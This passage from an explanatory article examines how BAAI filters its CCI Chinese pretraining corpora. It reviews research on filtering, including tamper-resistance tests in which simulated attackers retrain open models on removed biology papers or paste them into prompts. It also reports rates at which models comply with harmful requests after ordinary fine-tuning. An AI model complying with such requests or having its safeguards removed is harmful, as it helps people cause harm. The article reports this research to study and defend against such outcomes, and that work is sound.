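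This doesn't make BAAI's filtering a mistake. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full 240-trillion-token crawl, dropping the filters might start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some three billion times the computing in one of BAAI's test runs. Less computing is needed to reach that point when the pool of text is smaller, so it should come sooner for Chinese than for English. But Mohri and colleagues measured prediction of English text, and did not look at whether a model picks up abuse or falsehoods from the junk. Their result is mainly a reason not to throw away scarce text permanently, and a filter that loses 62 percent of good pages throws away a lot of it. Publishing the scores along with the pages would avoid the problem by letting users set their own threshold.

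BAAI has trained larger models on CCI 4.0 in OpenSeek, a project that aims to produce open models that surpass DeepSeek's, according to BAAI's *OpenSeek* page on GitHub. The smallest of these models has 1.4 billion parameters, of which 0.4 billion are active for each token. *OpenSeek-Small-v1-Baseline Model Documentation* reports that it scored 30.19 on C-Eval and 30.25 on CMMLU after training on 100 billion tokens. Only 6 percent of the model's training text was Chinese web pages, and nearly two-thirds was synthetic reasoning.

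BAAI then trained the same design on 720 billion tokens, about a tenth of them from Chinese web pages. In BAAI's *OpenSeek-Small v1 Model Documentation*, this model scores 24.2 on C-Eval and 24.7 on CMMLU, no better than guessing. These scores can't be compared with the earlier model's, because this model was given five worked examples before each question and the earlier one had none. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, tested under the same conditions as the new model, scored 54.2 and 53.0. Alibaba trained it on far more text, so the gap is weak evidence of the quality of CCI, but it does show that a small model can learn much more Chinese than any of BAAI's test models did.

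The largest model in BAAI's *OpenSeek* collection on Hugging Face dates from 2026 and has 10.6 billion parameters. BAAI made it by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and training the result on another 2 trillion tokens. According to *OpenSeek-Mid-v1*, it averages 69.99 over 14 tests, slightly above the 69.20 of the larger Qwen3-14B. None of the tests is a Chinese test. The top-scoring Chinese text from CCI 4.0 made up 1.26 percent of the additional training data, about 26 billion tokens, a smaller share than machine-translated questions and answers.

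## How harmful text is removed, and whether that makes models safer

Test scores like these measure a model's abilities, but Lin's argument was about what a model should not do. To prevent such behavior, BAAI relies on safety filtering, which removes text judged harmful, illegal or private.

### The filters in each version of CCI

For CCI 1.0, BAAI removed text that matched a keyword list or spam rules. Keyword filters can process large amounts of text quickly, but they match words without regard to meaning. A list that includes the Chinese word for suicide will catch a page that encourages it and also a page that gives the number of a crisis line. The filter will also miss insults that don't use the listed words, and Chinese internet users have long evaded censors by replacing banned words with ones that sound the same.

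For CCI 3.0, Wang and colleagues excluded whole websites, both those known for pornography and those classed as harmful under unnamed safety standards. Because this filter works by domain, disguised spellings can't get text past it. It also seems to work on its main targets, since the outside audit by Zhang and colleagues found little pornographic or gambling text in CCI 3.0. But it can't separate harmful text from harmless text on the same site. CCI 3.0 includes social media, where one domain may carry recipes, threats and strangers' home addresses, and the filter has to keep or exclude all of it.

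For CCI 4.0, Liu and colleagues deleted segments of Chinese text that contained words from a sensitive-word list. They also processed identity-card and phone numbers, presumably by masking them, and had a model score each sample for toxicity, which roughly means abusive or hateful language. Deleting a segment keeps the rest of the page but can change its meaning. If an article repeats a racist rumour in mild words and then condemns it with a listed word, the filter deletes only the condemnation, leaving the rumour in the data.

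Liu and colleagues don't name the toxicity model, give the score at which they drop a page, or publish the word list. In one place they describe the model as only flagging harmful text, so it may not have removed any. Wang and colleagues don't list the sites they excluded, and neither group reports how much text its safety filters removed.

Such secrecy is common. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several leading developers say they filter harmful text from their training data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes filters for sexual content and personal data in a few sentences and leaves detecting individual harms for later. BAAI is at least more open than developers who keep their corpus private, because anyone can search the Chinese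 text it releases for what the filters missed.

Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee the removal of all sensitive or harmful content, and they advise users to add their own safeguards. Some adult text may remain, since "Adult" was one of the subjects they used to sort pages for the fluency filter, though the toxicity step may have caught some of it.

Neither group tested whether its safety filters make a model safer. Their benchmarks cover exam questions, common sense and reasoning. A safety test would measure how often a model writes abuse, explains how to make a weapon or recites somebody's phone number. Wang and colleagues could have adapted their before-and-after comparison of quality filtering to test safety filtering.

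### What Chinese rules count as harmful

In July 2023, a month after Lin's lecture, seven Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services. Lin Tao notes that Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion or endangers national security, listing it alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. They exempt research that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't bind BAAI as the publisher of a corpus. A company that builds a public chatbot on that corpus has to comply.

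TC260-003, a technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, set the numerical limits. Developers must not collect text from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also have people read at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96 percent of those items must pass. Software must check at least a tenth of the set, and 98 percent of what it checks must pass. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which include subversion, damage to the country's image, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. A national standard that builds on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

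These limits could still allow many harmful records, since 2 percent of a corpus the size of CCI 2.0 is about 3.6 million records. Every failure also counts equally toward the percentage, though a few pages of good instructions for growing a pathogen could matter more than a million insults.

Abuse, dangerous knowledge, private data and forbidden political speech all count towards the same limit, but filtering affects them differently. The best evidence comes from researchers outside BAAI who trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They worked mainly with English, so their results may not fully apply to Chinese.

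### Dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on such subjects. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict filter, used late in training, ran these documents through a classifier and removed only those the classifier flagged.

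They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. When the test hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker who downloads a filtered model and trains it on the missing papers. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

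This strongly supports Lin's view that the base model matters, especially for open models. But a filtered model can still use a dangerous paper if someone pastes it into the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text blocked this, but no defence tested held up when attackers both pasted in the text and trained the model further.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared a filter that drops whole documents with one that hides only the relevant words and phrases. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they hid medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they dropped medical documents instead, it matched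 an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Hiding words and phrases slightly weakened the models in biology, the neighbouring subject, but the researchers detected no damage in more distant subjects.

On this evidence, removing segments, as CCI 4.0 does, is better than removing whole sites, as CCI 3.0 does, provided that the filter takes the context of words into account. Unlike a fixed word list, Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, so it can distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. They also found that filtering out a subject becomes more effective as models grow, whereas the benefit of quality filtering may shrink.

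Moonshot AI, one of the companies that supplied text for CCI 4.0, applied the idea to a commercial model in October 2026, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

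The result doesn't show that filtering pretraining text fails. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot probably filtered only the data for that later training. Knowledge of hacking may also be harder to remove than knowledge of biology, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw already knows much of what it needs to exploit one.

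### Why removing abuse can backfire

For abuse, the evidence is much less favorable to clean text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They then rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The average was 41.4 with no 4chan text and 49.5 when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training text. So far, Lin would expect these results.

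The model that had read 4chan became the less toxic of the two once Li and colleagues tried to correct them. One method, steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Under strong steering, the clean model's toxicity score was 19.8 and the 4chan model's was 2.6. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. But even weak steering brought the 4chan model down to 16.3, below the clean model's best result, with very little loss of that ability. A common kind of tuning, which trains a model to prefer better answers, lowered the clean model's score only to 38.9 and the 4chan model's to 27.5. Li and colleagues think that a model which has seen plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. The 4chan model's advantage under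 steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found something similar with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and varied the models' pretraining data. After the same safety tuning, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then tuned them on school mathematics, as an ordinary customer might, and measured how often they complied with such requests afterwards.

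| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags on harmful text | 8.4% |

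The model trained on only the safest pages did worst. The five-point gap between it and the unfiltered model is not large, and keeping only the safest pages is much stricter than deleting sensitive words. The fall from 43.8 to 20.0 percent is harder to dismiss, and it came from adding text. The rewritten pages kept the facts and explained the harm. In one example, a parent answers a child's questions about a photograph of a lynching.

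O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models themselves and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but works poorly on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can't work out a laboratory protocol if it wasn't trained on the relevant papers, whereas it can form an insult from words it learned elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far, including those of Rathi and Radford, whose models learned to refuse medical questions more readily after the finer filter had hidden medical text from them.

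Research on image generators supports the same conclusion. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering the training images made a generator safer, but that later tuning on only safe images still raised its rate of unsafe output. By contrast, the filtered biology models learned nothing dangerous from further training on Wikipedia text.

For Lin's argument, this means a clean corpus is a poor substitute for teaching a model how to behave. She did tell Tencent's interviewer that she wanted to instil goodness during pretraining, and Maini and colleagues supply a method, which she lacked. It also seems best to add the teaching material early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found better results when it was added at the beginning or a fifth of the way through. BAAI could support this work by releasing toxicity scores and leaving more of the abusive text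 in, so that developers can tag it, rewrite it or drop it. A careless developer, however, might do none of these and end up with a more toxic base model.

### Personal data in a public corpus

Masking identity-card and phone numbers removes what Lin Tao calls direct identifiers, which point to one person by themselves. It leaves details such as birthplace, sex and employer, which can identify someone in combination. For example, a post about the only female surgeon at a small county hospital identifies her even without her phone number.

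Lin Tao proposes letting developers of general-purpose models keep some personal data in the training text, or remove only direct identifiers, as long as they manage the data safely and the model's output is safe. Full anonymisation is expensive, the legal standard for it is vague, and small firms can't afford to have people check every record. He cites research which found that after the European Union's privacy law took effect, firms there cut their use of data by nearly a quarter relative to North American firms.

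This is reasonable for a company that keeps its corpus on its own servers. It suits CCI less well, because BAAI gives the text itself to thousands of people. Checking a chatbot's answers does not protect the surgeon from someone who downloads the corpus and searches for her hospital. Removing duplicates slightly reduces the other risk, that a model will reproduce her details, because models memorise repeated passages more easily.

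### Political content

Forbidden political speech is different because people disagree about whether it is harmful. Liu and colleagues say their sensitive-word filter is partly for "compliance with usage norms". A Beijing laboratory's list for that purpose probably includes political terms, but outsiders can't tell which ones, or how much historical writing and journalism the filter also removed.

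Li Dong wants political standards to be a "hard constraint" on what enters a national corpus. He would have reviewers check each text's political stance, and would take text on current affairs from official sources such as Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party propaganda department's study app. The best argument for his position is that no corpus is neutral. He says that more than 92 percent of the text behind models like ChatGPT is in English and less than 0.1 percent is in Chinese. A Chinese student who asks such a model about Chinese history gets an answer shaped largely by what foreigners wrote, and nobody in China had a say in choosing that text either.

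He is also right that the selection matters. Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in open training corpora, and showed that further training on it makes a model answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions. But this evidence also counts against Li Dong's proposal for a free corpus that favours official sources and becomes the world's standard source of Chinese text. If state media already biases models, such a corpus would bias them further. His example of the danger, a man in Gansu province who used ChatGPT to fabricate news, has little to do with training text, because a model trained only on official sources could write fake news just as well.

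The biology experiments suggest that the effects of political filtering may also last. The facts of what happened in Beijing in June 1989 are precise, and they appear in relatively few Chinese documents on the open web. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about what filtering removes, a word list will delete such facts more reliably than it deletes abuse, and later tuning won't easily restore them. CCI 4.0 may partly avoid this problem because its sensitive-word filter covers only Chinese text, so a bilingual model can learn from the English two-thirds, though a model trained only on the Chinese part could not.

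### Inputs or outputs

Lin Tao's general rule for regulators is "lenient on entry, strict on exit". He applies it to copyright and personal data and doesn't discuss political speech, but the reasoning extends to other kinds of content. Regulators can see what a model does by checking its output, but if they check training text they have to guess how each page will affect the model, and the experiments with abusive text show how wrong that guess can be. Strict rules on training text also burden every researcher who trains a model, including those who will never offer it to the public.

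The rule works only where somebody controls a model's output, and nobody does once a developer has published the model's weights. The case for strictly filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is therefore strong for open models, and O'Brien and colleagues report that their filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The case for filtering out abusive text is weak, because developers may need to train a model on such text before they can teach it not to produce it.

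If China applied Lin Tao's rule to political speech, chatbots there would still refuse to discuss 1989, but Chinese accounts of it could stay in the open corpora. Historians could search those accounts, and developers abroad could train models that discuss 1989. Li Dong would presumably count that as a failure of the policy.
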